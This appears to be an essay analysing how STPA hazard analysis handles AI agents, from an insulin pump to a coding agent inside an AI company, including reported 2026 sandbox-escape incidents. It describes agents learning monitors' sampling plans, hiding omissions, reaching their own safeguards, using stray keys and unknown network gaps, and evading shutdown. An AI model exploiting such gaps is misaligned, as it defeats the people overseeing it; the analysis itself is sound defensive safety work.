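Most of this list would apply to any automatic pump. Only the first two items depend on the agent having learned its behaviour, and both concern mistakes made before the patient wears the device. The work was at the research stage, so the analysis did not consider how people would run the device in practice, though a separate diagram for patient care adds a physician who prescribes the device and a caregiver who may fail to step in when it malfunctions.

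### Where adaptation goes in the diagram

An agent of this kind could keep learning while in use. Rismani and colleagues argue that STPA can account for this because an analyst can record each change in the diagram. The analyst records a change in the AI's output under a control action, and a change in its internal representation of the world under a process model. If the company starts to evaluate the AI differently, the analyst changes the feedback between the AI and its developers.

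Three imaginary changes to the insulin pump put this to the test.

In the first, the agent learns to give larger doses in the evening. The control action is still "set the amount", so the analyst can keep the diagram and add evening doses to the contexts in the table. Somebody has to notice the larger doses, but the pump's records would show them.

Next, suppose the agent starts to represent the patient's condition differently, but its doses have not yet changed. This change belongs in the process model, which the diagram includes for every controller. But the developers and users Rismani and colleagues spoke to reported little insight into what their models had learned, so the analyst would not know what to write there.

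Now suppose the agent starts to receive data about meals from the patient's phone. This new feedback channel is a structural change. If the manufacturer added it in a software update, redrawing the diagram is routine. If the agent found the connection by itself, the change may not be announced, and the old diagram would look as complete as before.

STPA's notation can represent all three changes, so the claim holds for any change that an analyst notices and adds to the diagram, but the notation can't detect changes. The PHASE guideline tells analysts to update their work, especially when the control structure changes, and warns that some generative systems develop capabilities that may amount to new control actions. It does not explain how an analyst would learn of these capabilities in time.

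The guideline also adds a class of loss scenarios in which an AI's capabilities outgrow its safeguards because of retraining, updates or wider use. Rismani and colleagues overstate the case by calling this class unique to AI. Wider use also invalidated old assumptions about the pacemakers in Leveson's example, which were given to patients they weren't designed for. The paper uses an insulin pump to illustrate adaptation, but none of the seven loss scenarios describes an agent whose dosing changes while the patient is wearing the pump.

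Redrawing the control structure also takes time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine learning components, has analysts repeat the process with the modified control structure and describes STPA as labour-intensive. For *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three image-generator diagrams. A team could repeat that work for every major software release, but not every time a coding agent came across a password.

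Rismani and colleagues note that none of their cases involves agentic AI, though they expect a map of who has control, and who lacks it, to help with such systems. They also note that a diagram of control and feedback captures social influence poorly, a limitation that matters for an agent that operates among people.

### Agents under a human controller

Language models have since begun to appear in STPA diagrams. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, treats a language model that helps write hazard analyses as one of several controllers, alongside automatic checks and an engineer on call.

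In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treated an advanced AI as part of the controlled process, supervised by a human controller. The controller can change the AI's instructions, add safeguards or shut it down, and receives feedback on its behavior. Barrett and colleagues examined how the AI could make each part of this loop fail.

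They described 16 loss scenarios. Five concern how the controller makes decisions, six its process model, four the controlled process, and one the actuators and sensors. For example, a company may depend on the AI so heavily that it won't switch the AI off, even when it sees that it should. The controller may underestimate the AI because the AI hid some of its abilities during testing. Or the AI may understand the system's purpose better than the controller does and ignore a command that would make things worse.

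Barrett and colleagues arranged such causes in a table readable in either direction. A safety engineer starts from a hazard and works back to causes, using the rows as prompts in the fourth step of an ordinary STPA. Someone who makes rules for AI can start from a characteristic, such as deception, and follow it forward to the hazards. They offer the table as a starting point and do not claim it is exhaustive or better than tables built on other methods.

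One published use of STPA concerns an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor the chats of suspected terrorists and flag any plan for a bombing. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it responds to, or take it out of service.

The trial had one loss (a bomb explodes in a crowded area), one hazard (a bomb threat goes unidentified), four unsafe control actions and 13 loss scenarios. All four unsafe control actions belong to the human controller, who might leave an inadequate agent running, remove it too late, update it unnecessarily, or put it back into service in the mistaken belief that it is safe. Under the handbook's rules, that mistaken belief belongs in the fourth step. The agent's own flags are treated as part of the controlled process,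 so they are never examined as control actions.

Some of the scenarios would be easy to overlook. In one, the agent finds and starts relying on patterns that predict an attack better than the terms its controllers chose. The controllers notice it skipping chats that contain their terms and correct it, which makes an attack more likely to go unnoticed. Every part of the loop has worked roughly as intended, but the controllers' process model is out of date.

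Two other scenarios go beyond the loop that Barrett and colleagues set out to study. In one, the agent has learned how the controllers choose their samples and behaves well when it expects a check. In the other, it forms its own view of a group of suspects, partly through contact with agents in other systems, and hides the resulting omissions. The system description gives the agent access to the internet, news and intelligence data, but doesn't mention the sampling plan or any link to other agents. Both are new sources of information for the agent, and in that sense new sensors.

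Barrett and colleagues record these as causes and keep the same control structure. It would have been worth returning to the second step to add an arrow from the sampling plan to the agent. The analyst would then have to ask who allowed the agent to see the plan, and could write the constraint that no agent may access the plan for checking its work.

The agency is fictional, and the people who wrote the table also applied it. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows fitted the case. This shows that the table can prompt an analyst who knows it well. Independent analysts would need to apply it to a real system to find out whether it prompts them to think of the right things.

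Barrett and colleagues mention two earlier demonstrations, both from 2025. Elif Ayvali applied STPA during AI development, and Simon Mylius applied it to a language-model agent deployed inside an AI company. Mylius found that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Carlucci and colleagues have since studied agents of this kind.

### What Barrett and colleagues exclude

Barrett and colleagues deliberately study a simple arrangement, in which a single human controls one process that contains AI, and they consider it only while the system is in operation. They sketch other arrangements, including layers of management and regulation above the controller, but do not study them. They exclude systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, and controllers that are partly human and partly AI. They also exclude AI that improves itself or modifies its own training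 process or architecture.

They say that whether their framework applies to far more capable AI is an open question, on which no evidence can yet exist. They support its applicability with the analogy of a chief executive, who controls an organisation of thousands of people that is far more capable than any one person. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations like this. But they accept that AI may differ from people in speed, in how strongly it has been pushed towards a goal, and in how widely it can deceive. The need for members to persuade one another also limits how quickly an organisation can escape its chief executive's control.

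A more basic objection is that if nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI, no effective control structure for it could exist, and drawing one might seem pointless. Barrett and colleagues reply that the exercise could still show designers that the system they have in mind is uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

In the late-stop example, the design fails if the agent can do irreversible harm before its operator can stop it and nothing else in the design can prevent or delay the harm. Most omissions from the diagram would not change this conclusion. A password missing from the diagram, for instance, would give the agent another way to do harm but would not make the operator any faster. An overlooked safeguard could reverse the conclusion, but engineers tend to know about their own safeguards. A favourable conclusion is much less secure, because the same missing password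 could overturn it. STPA may therefore be more dependable for rejecting a design than for approving one, although a rejection applies only to the arrangement in the diagram.

### Who can change the diagram

In the case studies by Rismani, Qi, Barrett and their colleagues, people around the AI can change its control structure, but no diagram shows the AI doing so. The sepsis system becomes a controller because a hospital makes its use compulsory. The emergency brake's learning all takes place inside a controller whose connections stay the same. The insulin agent may adapt its doses, but it doesn't acquire a second device. Nobody had to rule out structural changes by these systems, because the systems had no evident means of making any.

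The chat-monitoring agent is the exception, but it gains new sources of information only in the loss scenarios, and the diagram is never updated to include them. Barrett and colleagues also exclude in advance the systems most likely to change their own structure, such as groups of agents and self-modifying AI.

Analysts did not model structure more carefully when the AI had more freedom. They drew two diagrams for a statistical formula that can only raise an alarm, one for each answer to who has authority over whom, but only one for an agent with access to the internet and national intelligence data.

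## An STPA of a coding agent inside an AI company

Coding agents used inside AI companies have a more obvious way to change their own control structure than an insulin pump does. They work on the company's code, and some of that code may monitor or restrict them. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to such an agent and published their tables in full, so readers can check how much of the danger from structural change STPA identified.

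The company in the study is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from laws, research and the public documents of AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do not claim that any real company works exactly this way. They gave it a fairly strong set of safeguards. Automated monitors watch the agents' work and pass a small share of cases to people. At least some agents run in sandboxes. Staff normally review code before merging it, and they usually have to approve any command outside the permitted types. The analysis covers the risks that remain with these safeguards in place.

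"Loss of control" here means that people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, undo or stop an AI's changes to internal code, infrastructure, testing or deployment soon enough to prevent serious harm. This can happen without an agent escaping, and a review queue that has grown too long could be enough to cause it.

### Six losses and eight hazards

The company can lose proprietary information, reputation, revenue, legal standing, or human control over its infrastructure or code, and it can violate its own ethical standards and safety policies. The study concentrates on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control. The list excludes deaths because the system boundary is the company, and Carlucci and colleagues treat wider harm as a loss to society that a company-level analysis should not try to cover.

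They then name eight hazards. The right-hand column below shows how many of the study's 22 unsafe control actions are linked to each hazard. One action can be linked to several hazards.

| Hazard | Linked unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| The agent has permissions that its task does not require | 11 |
| The company adopts the agent's output without effective independent checks | 13 |
| Critical monitoring data passes only through automated filters before it reaches a person | 3 |
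| Safeguards do not match the agent's actual abilities or autonomy | 18 |
| The agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for | 11 |
| The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in | 2 |
| The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to evaluate it | 1 |
| Technical dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | 6 |

In several of these hazards, the control structure no longer matches the intended one. Excess permissions give the agent actuators or sensors it should not have. An agent that influences its own evaluation has gained some control over its controllers. Dependencies that block a shutdown disable a control action that the diagram still shows.

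Each hazard has three safety constraints: one to prevent it, one to get out of it, and one to recover after a loss. For excess permissions, the company must keep permissions to the minimum for the task. If that fails, it must detect the mismatch and revoke the extra permissions before the agent can use them. If the agent has already used them and losses have occurred, the company must also undo what followed, including any accounts or services the agent created. These constraints account for changes to the control structure, but the second is very hard to meet because an agent can act so quickly.

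### Twenty-two unsafe control actions

The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight body at the top, a software engineer who works with the agent, and the agent itself, which works on the company's codebase. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes. The three controllers have seven control actions between them, and the cells below give the number of unsafe control actions the study found for each.

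| Controller | Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Stop an instance of the agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineer | Instruct the agent by chat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineer | Change the agent's permissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight | Stop an instance of the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight | Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
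| Agent | Write code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent | Run commands | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

People account for 16 of the 22 and the agent for six. The agent can fail to write code when it has a valid task, write code with vulnerabilities or backdoors (hidden ways in), start before it has the full specification, or continue after the engineer cancels the task. It can also fail to run a command the task needs, or run commands that go beyond the task.

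Carlucci and colleagues single out the oversight body's late stop, and a real case followed a few months later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. OpenAI now has a central stop system which, according to the company's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also stops output if the system itself goes down. This shortens the last two delays in the loop, but not the time people need to notice a problem and decide to intervene. In the composite company, a person typically sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction has ended. At that pace, the agent would have had at least half an hour before anyone decided to stop it.

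The table has no entries for wrong duration and none for the timing of "run commands", although a program can easily keep running after its task is over. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a full application of STPA would find more unsafe control actions.

Some of the links between unsafe actions and hazards are also weak. The study links a late stop by the oversight body to three hazards, but not to the one that seems to fit best, an agent that works faster than its overseers can step in. It also links stopping an agent that is working normally to safeguards that do not match the agent's abilities, and this connection is hard to follow. The study later gives a better reason to call this stop unsafe, which is that it can interrupt a multi-step operation and leave the system corrupted. But none of the eight hazards describes a corrupted system. By Leveson and Thomas's rule, an unsafe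 action that fits none of the listed hazards suggests that one is missing, as the half-converted file did in the earlier example.

### From 250 scenarios to 35 types

To explain how the 22 unsafe control actions could arise, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write loss scenarios in all four of Thomas's classes. It produced about 250, or roughly 11 for each unsafe control action. The researchers checked the scenarios and found them far too specific for such a simple diagram, so a separate instance of the model sorted them into general types. The paper reports about 30 types but lists 35.

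| Where the loop goes wrong | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision on correct feedback | 10 | A reviewer stops looking closely after months of good work; each controller assumes that another will act |
| Bad feedback | 9 | The signal gets lost among routine data; it measures something related to safety but not safety itself |
| Action not carried out as given | 7 | The stop reaches the wrong instance; the command has to pass through another controller |
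| Process not responding as expected | 9 | Harmful output has already spread to other systems; programs that the agent started keep running |

Most of these would be familiar in a hospital or a chemical plant. Testing the model alone would reveal almost none of them, which is a point in STPA's favour.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model to generate scenarios can skew which ones get considered and does not guarantee full coverage, and they ask readers to treat the types as candidates. Checking the 250 scenarios can remove bad ones but can't add those the model didn't generate. Sorting them into types could lose a few more, since an unusual scenario may end up in a category that hides what was unusual about it.

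Other evidence on language models in STPA has the same gap. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people rated a model's output on a brake controller from the STPA handbook and judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. These scores don't measure how many important unsafe control actions and loss scenarios the model missed. The raters may also have been generous. The first five scenarios include an autopilot malfunction in mid-flight and the structural failure of a wing, which have little to do with brakes. Since only one scenario got a lower rating, at least one of those two must have been judged correct and useful.

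Coverage in the coding-agent study is uneven. The oversight body's failure to stop a harmful agent is linked to 11 of the 35 types, but the agent's writing of vulnerable or malicious code is linked to only one, in which a controller trusts past performance too much and stops checking. That may explain how a flaw gets past someone, but not why an agent would write a backdoor. Some types do allow for an agent that misleads its overseers or resists being stopped, but in the list they explain why people fail to stop the agent. Either the model never produced a deliberate cause for the harmful code, or the sorting merged it into something else.

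Carlucci and colleagues choose not to rank any of this by risk, because a ranking would need data on how often such things happen and how bad they are, and the public record has neither. They point out that catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so it has no historical rate. This seems reasonable, but an engineer who receives 35 types in no order of importance still has to decide where to begin. They suggest that a developer with access to its own incident records do the ranking.

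### Hazards that the table barely reaches

Structural change appears in the scenario types as well as in the hazards. In one type, the agent keeps access that the company believes it has withdrawn. In others, the agent's programs keep running after the agent stops, the agent runs somewhere its controller does not know about, or it works around a restriction. STPA's fourth step is meant to identify such scenarios.

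The agent has only two control actions, writing code and running commands. Yet Carlucci and colleagues state in their description of the company for the study that internal agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to modify them. The researchers took this from OpenAI's account of how it monitors its own coding agents.

An attempt to change a safeguard would still be a command, so the row for commands beyond the task loosely covers it. But that row links to five hazards, and the agent's influence over its own evaluation is not one of them. Only the row on harmful code links to that hazard. Someone who used the table to decide what the agent must never do would find a general ban on straying from the task, but nothing about monitors or tests.

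This happens because analysts write the hazards before they draw any arrows, but build the table of unsafe control actions from the arrows. A hazard can therefore mention tests, monitoring tools and training data even if the diagram does not show anyone controlling them. In this study, the diagram's lack of detail made the gap more likely. Carlucci and colleagues kept it coarse so that it would stay readable, and treated monitoring, review and sandboxing as parts of the larger control loops rather than as separate objects that the agent could act on.

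Analysts can use the mismatch as a check. Leveson and Thomas's rule about missing hazards should also work in reverse, so if hardly any unsafe actions are linked to a hazard, an arrow may be missing. Because the links are loose, a low count isn't proof by itself, but a count of one out of 22 is worth rechecking.

Here the repair would be quite simple. The analyst adds the safeguards to the drawing as a controlled process, puts the team that maintains them above it, and draws an arrow from the agent if the agent can reach them. The usual four questions then produce entries that the published table lacks, for example:

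- The agent changes an alert rule while it is fixing unrelated code.
- The maintenance team does not restore the rule when the change has made a monitor less sensitive.

This analysis stays within the handbook. It worked only because the analyst already had a hazard that mentions evaluation and a public statement that agents can get at their safeguards. The analyst would have missed a route to the monitor that nobody knew about, like the forgotten password in the earlier example.

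### Four control actions without a controller

The drawing may also be wrong before any agent alters it. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to check for this. Fleming designed STECA for projects that exist only as a "concept of operations", a written account of how a system is supposed to work (*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, 2015). The analyst turns the account into control loops and looks for missing pieces, so that engineers can fix the concept before building anything. Fleming demonstrated it on a concept that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing.

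AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' safety frameworks and reports and from Californian and European law. They assumed the company follows practices universal in the industry. Where they could not tell from the sources who governs those practices, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and marked each as evidenced, violated or unknown.

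The resulting model has 15 controllers: five AI systems that monitor or review, four pieces of infrastructure such as the sandbox, and six human roles. The coding agent appears only as a controlled process, in ordinary coding, long autonomous runs, and research in which several agents share findings. The model therefore has no way to represent anything the agent might do to its safeguards, even though the model's source text mentions the possibility.

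The model lists 21 control relationships, and four of them have no named controller:

- setting and maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Five relationships also lack any stated feedback channel. Two of these belong to the executive responsible for safety, who decides how far to scale up models and whether to deploy one internally before its audit is complete. The public documents give much more detail about day-to-day enforcement. They describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, security tests and sandboxes, but not who writes the rules these enforce.

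The documents also give no one the stated job of pausing a model already in use if confidence in it drops. This gap is serious, but narrower than the one Carlucci and colleagues describe. They say the documents name somebody who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may cut it back, yet their own table gives the safety executive the power to restrict deployment as well as authorise it.

Carlucci and colleagues say these jobs may have internal owners the public doesn't know about. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is not among their sources, leaves much the same gap. It makes a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Californian law, and commits the company to reporting incidents by the required deadlines. It mentions response teams and an incident plan, but no particular role that files the reports. A whole company is too coarse a controller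 for STPA, because an analyst can't sensibly ask what it believes or how long it takes to decide. The framework is far more specific about how it can be changed, listing the officers who may propose changes and the board committee that sees the important ones.

The state may also receive some of the missing information in private. Anthropic explained when it endorsed the California law that companies give the state their summaries of risk from internal use confidentially, so the state may be able to check things that outside researchers can't.

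The STPA did not benefit from these findings, because Carlucci and colleagues ran the methods in parallel. Its diagram shows that the engineer can change permissions and the oversight body can stop an agent, but not that the policy behind the permissions has no known owner. They recommend running STECA first in future, which seems right, especially for access policy. They say a model's access to internal resources can grow over its working life. Suppose the log shows an agent reading a database that it could not reach last week. The operator could ask the access policy's owner whether the company granted the access, but if there is no owner, the operator has no reliable way to tell whether the company or the agent made the change.

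## When the agent gains new actuators or sensors

Suppose the agent did make the change. While repairing a program in its sandbox, the coding agent opens a settings file that someone copied in with the rest of the code. The file contains the key to an outside backup service, which stays connected to the company's databases to copy them every night. Anyone with the key can order a copy, restore an old version, delete a backup or create a download link. The agent needs an earlier version of a test file, and the key is the quickest way to get it.

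The company's STPA does not mention the key. How much of the analysis the company has to redo differs from step to step.

### One key, four steps

The losses and hazards need the least revision. H-2 is the hazard that work on a task reaches data or services outside that task by any means, so it includes using the key to reach other data. The losses may still need to be reviewed, because they cover only the company's own data and services. If the backup service also stores other firms' files, the agent could now harm people whom the analysts never counted as stakeholders.

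The control structure needs a new box for the backup service, with a command arrow from the agent and a feedback arrow returning to it. It also needs an arrow from the administrator who normally runs the service. Two controllers now command the same process, and the administrator doesn't know about the agent.

Only the agent sees the new feedback. One of the service's replies lists every database the company backs up. The operator's log records the agent's request but not the reply, and the reviewer sees only the finished change.

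In the third step, "order a job from the backup service" is a control action with four unanswered questions. The answers might be:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not order a second restore when its first has left a shared file half overwritten [H-3] |
| Given | The agent orders a download link when the backup contains customer records [H-2] |
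| Too early, too late, out of order | The agent orders a restore after other teams have saved new work, which the old version overwrites [H-3] |
| Ended too soon, kept up too long | The agent leaves a nightly copy job running after its task has ended [H-2] |

The old rows change too. If the operator stops the agent between two restore jobs, this may leave a database half old and half new. The key also adds one control action and at least one condition, which is whether the agent has a job running at the service. Going from three control actions and ten conditions to four and eleven raises the number of combinations to check from 12,288 to 32,768.

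The constraints from the fourth step are affected worst, although both would still pass a test inside the sandbox. The sandbox holds transfers to outside addresses for 100 seconds so that the operator can step in. An order for a download link is one short line of text with no customer data in it, so it triggers no alert, and the sandbox releases it after the 100 seconds. The records then go from the backup service to whoever has the link, without passing through the sandbox. The other constraint was that the stop command must end every program the agent has started, but the command does not reach the copy job, which runs on the backup company's computers.

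### How many questions a new tool adds

A tool that gives the agent one new control action adds four questions to the table. For the fourth step, Thomas combines the four ways an action can be unsafe with his four classes of scenario, which gives the analyst 16 outlines to fill in for each action. Twenty such tools add 80 questions and 320 outlines. That is a lot of work, but it grows only in proportion to the number of tools.

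Some dangers arise only when two control actions are combined. Restoring last month's database and running a clean-up script written for the current one may each be harmless, but running the script on the restored database could erase half of it. The ordinary STPA table covers control actions one at a time, so the analyst has to think of the other action and write it into the context. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to search systematically for unsafe combinations of control actions by different controllers. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extension revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Kopeikin needed an algorithm based on abstraction to keep the number of combinations manageable.

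The coding example shows how fast they multiply. It has three control actions already. If the agent gains *m* more, the number of pairs that include at least one new action is

3*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2

If either action in a pair can be unsafe in any of the four ways, each pair raises 16 questions.

| New control actions | Questions without pairs | New pairs | Questions about pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
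| 1 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 52 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 400 | 420 |
| 20 | 80 | 250 | 4,000 | 4,080 |

At a minute per question, an analyst would need seven hours for five new control actions and 68 hours for 20. Five is not many, since the backup key alone adds four if the analyst counts copying, restoring, deleting and sharing as separate actions.

Grouping tools reduces the number of questions. If all 20 tools only send data out, the analyst can treat them as one control action with 52 questions. But this is safe only if the tools also behave alike when something goes wrong. When the operator stops the agent, an upload from the sandbox ends but a job at the backup service continues, so grouping both under "sends data out" would hide the most important difference between them.

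These counts also assume that somebody knows about the tools. A key that nobody has noticed adds no questions to the table.

### A new sensor without a new action

A new sensor adds no rows to the table, because it brings no control action. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which has a language model carry out STPA, counts differently. It includes the paths along which an unsafe condition can travel from a sensor, through a controller, to an actuator. With *S* sensors, *C* controllers and *A* actuators, the number of unsafe control actions is

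4(*A* + *CA* + *SCA*)

With three of each, the formula gives 156, and a fourth sensor raises that to 192. The formula treats every sensor as feeding every controller and every controller as operating every actuator, so it overstates the number for the coding example. But a sensor can affect every decision of the controller that reads it.

Suppose the agent gains read access to the operator's log but no new control actions. The log refreshes once a minute. If the agent doesn't know when, its commands will wait an average of 30 seconds before the operator can see them, and the operator's whole loop will average 70 seconds. An agent that can see the refreshes could act just after one, making the loop take the full 100 seconds. The hold still works because the company based it on 100 seconds. A worst-case analysis gives some protection against new sensors because the analyst has already assumed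 bad timing, and the agent's knowledge only makes that timing more common.

Safeguards that depend on chance lack this protection. Suppose a monitor reads a random tenth of the agent's sessions and recognises every bad one it reads. If ten sessions are bad, the monitor has a 65% chance of catching at least one. If the agent knows which sessions the monitor will read, that chance can fall to zero. The imaginary agent that monitored suspected terrorists' chats had the same advantage because it had learned its controllers' sampling plan.

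Meanwhile, the operator's process model doesn't change. Thomas lists this flaw: a process model stays at its default because no feedback arrives to update it. The operator still believes the agent can't see the log, which was true when the company set up the sandbox. A quiet log used to be fairly good evidence that the agent was keeping to its task. It is now weaker evidence, but the operator knows of no reason to treat it differently.

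Companies sometimes provide such sensors themselves. In the composite company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed, the company keeps known gaps in its monitoring secret from the model it monitors. But it also lets its agents read the code of their own safeguards and has the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. There are good reasons for all of this, but an analyst should still draw what the agent learns this way as feedback to the agent, and ask whether the agent could use it to work out the secret gaps.

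More feedback can also make an agent safer. In the earlier example, the agent deleted live data because it wrongly believed the switch to a test database had worked. Seeing the database's actual status might have prevented that. A ban on all new sensors would therefore do some harm, so analysts need to look at what the new information describes. Information about the task helps the agent do its work, while information about its supervision could also help it avoid being caught.

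### Three places to put a gain in advance

An analyst can account for new actuators or sensors before anyone knows what they will be. Ordinary STPA has at least three places to do this, and each covers a different set of cases.

One is the agent's list of control actions, to which the analyst adds "acquire access". The usual questions then produce entries such as:

- The agent acquires a key that its task does not need [H-2].
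- The agent does not acquire access that it needs to repair a leak in the codebase [H-1].
- The agent keeps its access after the task has ended [H-2].

This identifies the danger before the agent uses the key. The controlled process is a little odd, because the action changes which other actions the agent can take. A bigger problem is that the entries cover only what the agent does, so they miss cases where an administrator grants it too much access or the backup company adds new powers to every existing key.

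The analyst could instead state a hazard over permissions, as Carlucci and colleagues did. A hazard is a state, so it doesn't matter who brought it about. Their constraint on recovery also requires the company to revoke derived credentials, such as keys that the agent obtained by using the original one. But a hazard over permissions doesn't cover access that nobody granted, such as a gap in a network filter, so comparing the agent's permissions with its task would find nothing wrong.

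The remaining place to look is the fourth step, in Thomas's class of scenarios where a process does not respond as expected. As with the forgotten password, the analyst asks how customer records could leave the company when no controller in the drawing has ordered a transfer. The analyst might then think of the backup service. This works for routes that nobody granted, and it starts from something the company wants to protect.

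Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario type of this sort, in which a process blocked by a restriction finds another way. They link it to only two unsafe control actions: a needless change of permissions, and the agent's failure to run a command that its task requires. They do not link it to the agent running commands beyond its task, though many workarounds would be commands of that kind.

| How the gain comes about | "Acquire access" as a control action | Hazard over permissions | Process does not respond as expected |
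|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a key in a file | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the key can affect a process in the drawing |
| An administrator grants too much access | No | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| The company withdraws access, but an old key still works | Yes, as access kept too long | Yes, if analysts check actual access and not only the written policy | No, this belongs to the class for commands that do not take effect |
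| The agent finds a gap in a network filter | Yes, if this counts as acquiring access | No | Yes, if the gap leads to a process in the drawing |
| The agent gains read access to the operator's log | Yes, if the agent sought the access | Yes | No, because the log itself does not change |

The hazard works best overall, and its main gap would close if it were reworded as "the agent can affect or observe something that its task does not require, whether or not anyone gave it permission." The other two can then help find ways this could happen. None of the three shows what the agent might do with a particular tool, so the four questions still need answers once someone finds such a tool.

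### "No channel outside the list"

Inverting the reworded hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must have no channel outside an approved list. This covers the backup key, the gap in the filter, the readable log and every case nobody has thought of. STPA's first step allows constraints this broad because the later steps make them more specific, but it is hard to see how they would do so for this one.

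Engineers can test the constraint on the late stop by staging the event it specifies (the first command that reaches outside the task) and checking that the specified person responds within the time limit. The constraint "no channel outside the list" specifies no event to stage, so to prove that it holds, a team would have to try every channel that is not on the list, and nobody can identify them all.

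Testing provides only limited evidence that a sandbox will contain an agent. Suppose a team tries 500 ways out of the sandbox and all of them fail. If the attempts were a random sample, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of such attempts would succeed. At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 attempts could still get out about 60 times. An agent could also concentrate on the most promising routes instead of choosing at random.

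Detection is difficult for a similar reason. Companies monitor the channels they know about, so an agent's use of an unknown channel may not appear in any log that people read. Carlucci and colleagues note that AI companies already recognise the risk of their models discovering unmonitored channels. But knowing about this risk doesn't help an engineer decide which part of the network to inspect.

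It may be easier to monitor what needs protection. The customer database could record every copy made of it, by any route. The copy the agent ordered would appear there beside the nightly ones, and an administrator could notice that nobody had scheduled it. This ties the constraint to an event that can be detected, at least for data the company knows is valuable. The record would not reveal a new sensor pointed at the operator's log, or harm to somebody else's systems.

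### Agents that went beyond their boundaries in 2026

All of this has happened in some form with real agents. In July 2026, OpenAI described tests of a new monitoring system for agents that work for long periods. In one case that the monitoring missed, a model noticed that a resource it expected was gone. It began exploring, logged in to other running machines assigned to the same employee, and tried but failed to log in to other employees' machines. It had no good reason to do this, and OpenAI judged the incident to be low severity.

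A hazard defined in terms of permissions would have covered this case in advance. The model could log in to the employee's other machines before it tried to, and comparing its access with its task should have shown that. The failed attempts suggest that the limits between employees worked.

The Hugging Face incident the same month was much more serious. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could show the full extent of the cyber risk.

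An STPA that drew its boundary around OpenAI would have had no box for Hugging Face and perhaps no loss for harm to it. Analysts could still have started from a loss such as "damage to another organisation's systems" without guessing the victim. The reduced safeguards would also have been a good context for an unsafe control action in which the tester starts a run when the model's usual safeguards are off and the isolation has not passed its checks.

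OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, during which it strengthened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that these upgrades proved insufficient.

The real incident mentioned earlier, in which a model was stopped late, began on 20 September while a research model was training on a search task. The system should have sent the model's internet traffic to a stored copy of the web, but the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two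 and a half hours, as Forkast reported in *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. IANS reported that OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

OpenAI had a safety case for this training, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. According to the company, as quoted by IANS, the case relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was a catch-all constraint, and it failed because of a gap that OpenAI had not closed. The monitoring assumption more or less held, since the alarm went off, but an alarm alone does not stop a training run.

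An STPA done beforehand could have identified most of what went wrong after the alarm. The automatic shutdown is a control action, and Thomas's class for commands that do not take effect prompts the analyst to ask what happens if the shutdown command never reaches the run. Adding up the delays would have led the analyst to ask how long people need when the automation fails. In September, they needed about ten times as long as the monitoring had taken to detect the breach.

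The analysts could also have listed the breach itself in general terms. If the drawing shows the network filter as a controller that can block requests, one entry in the table is "The filter does not block a request when the request goes to the live internet." In the fourth step, the analysts look for reasons this could happen. Thomas points out that a specialist in the system, rather than the person running the STPA, may have to supply the answer. A network engineer who took the question seriously might have found the gap, or might have found a different one and stopped looking.

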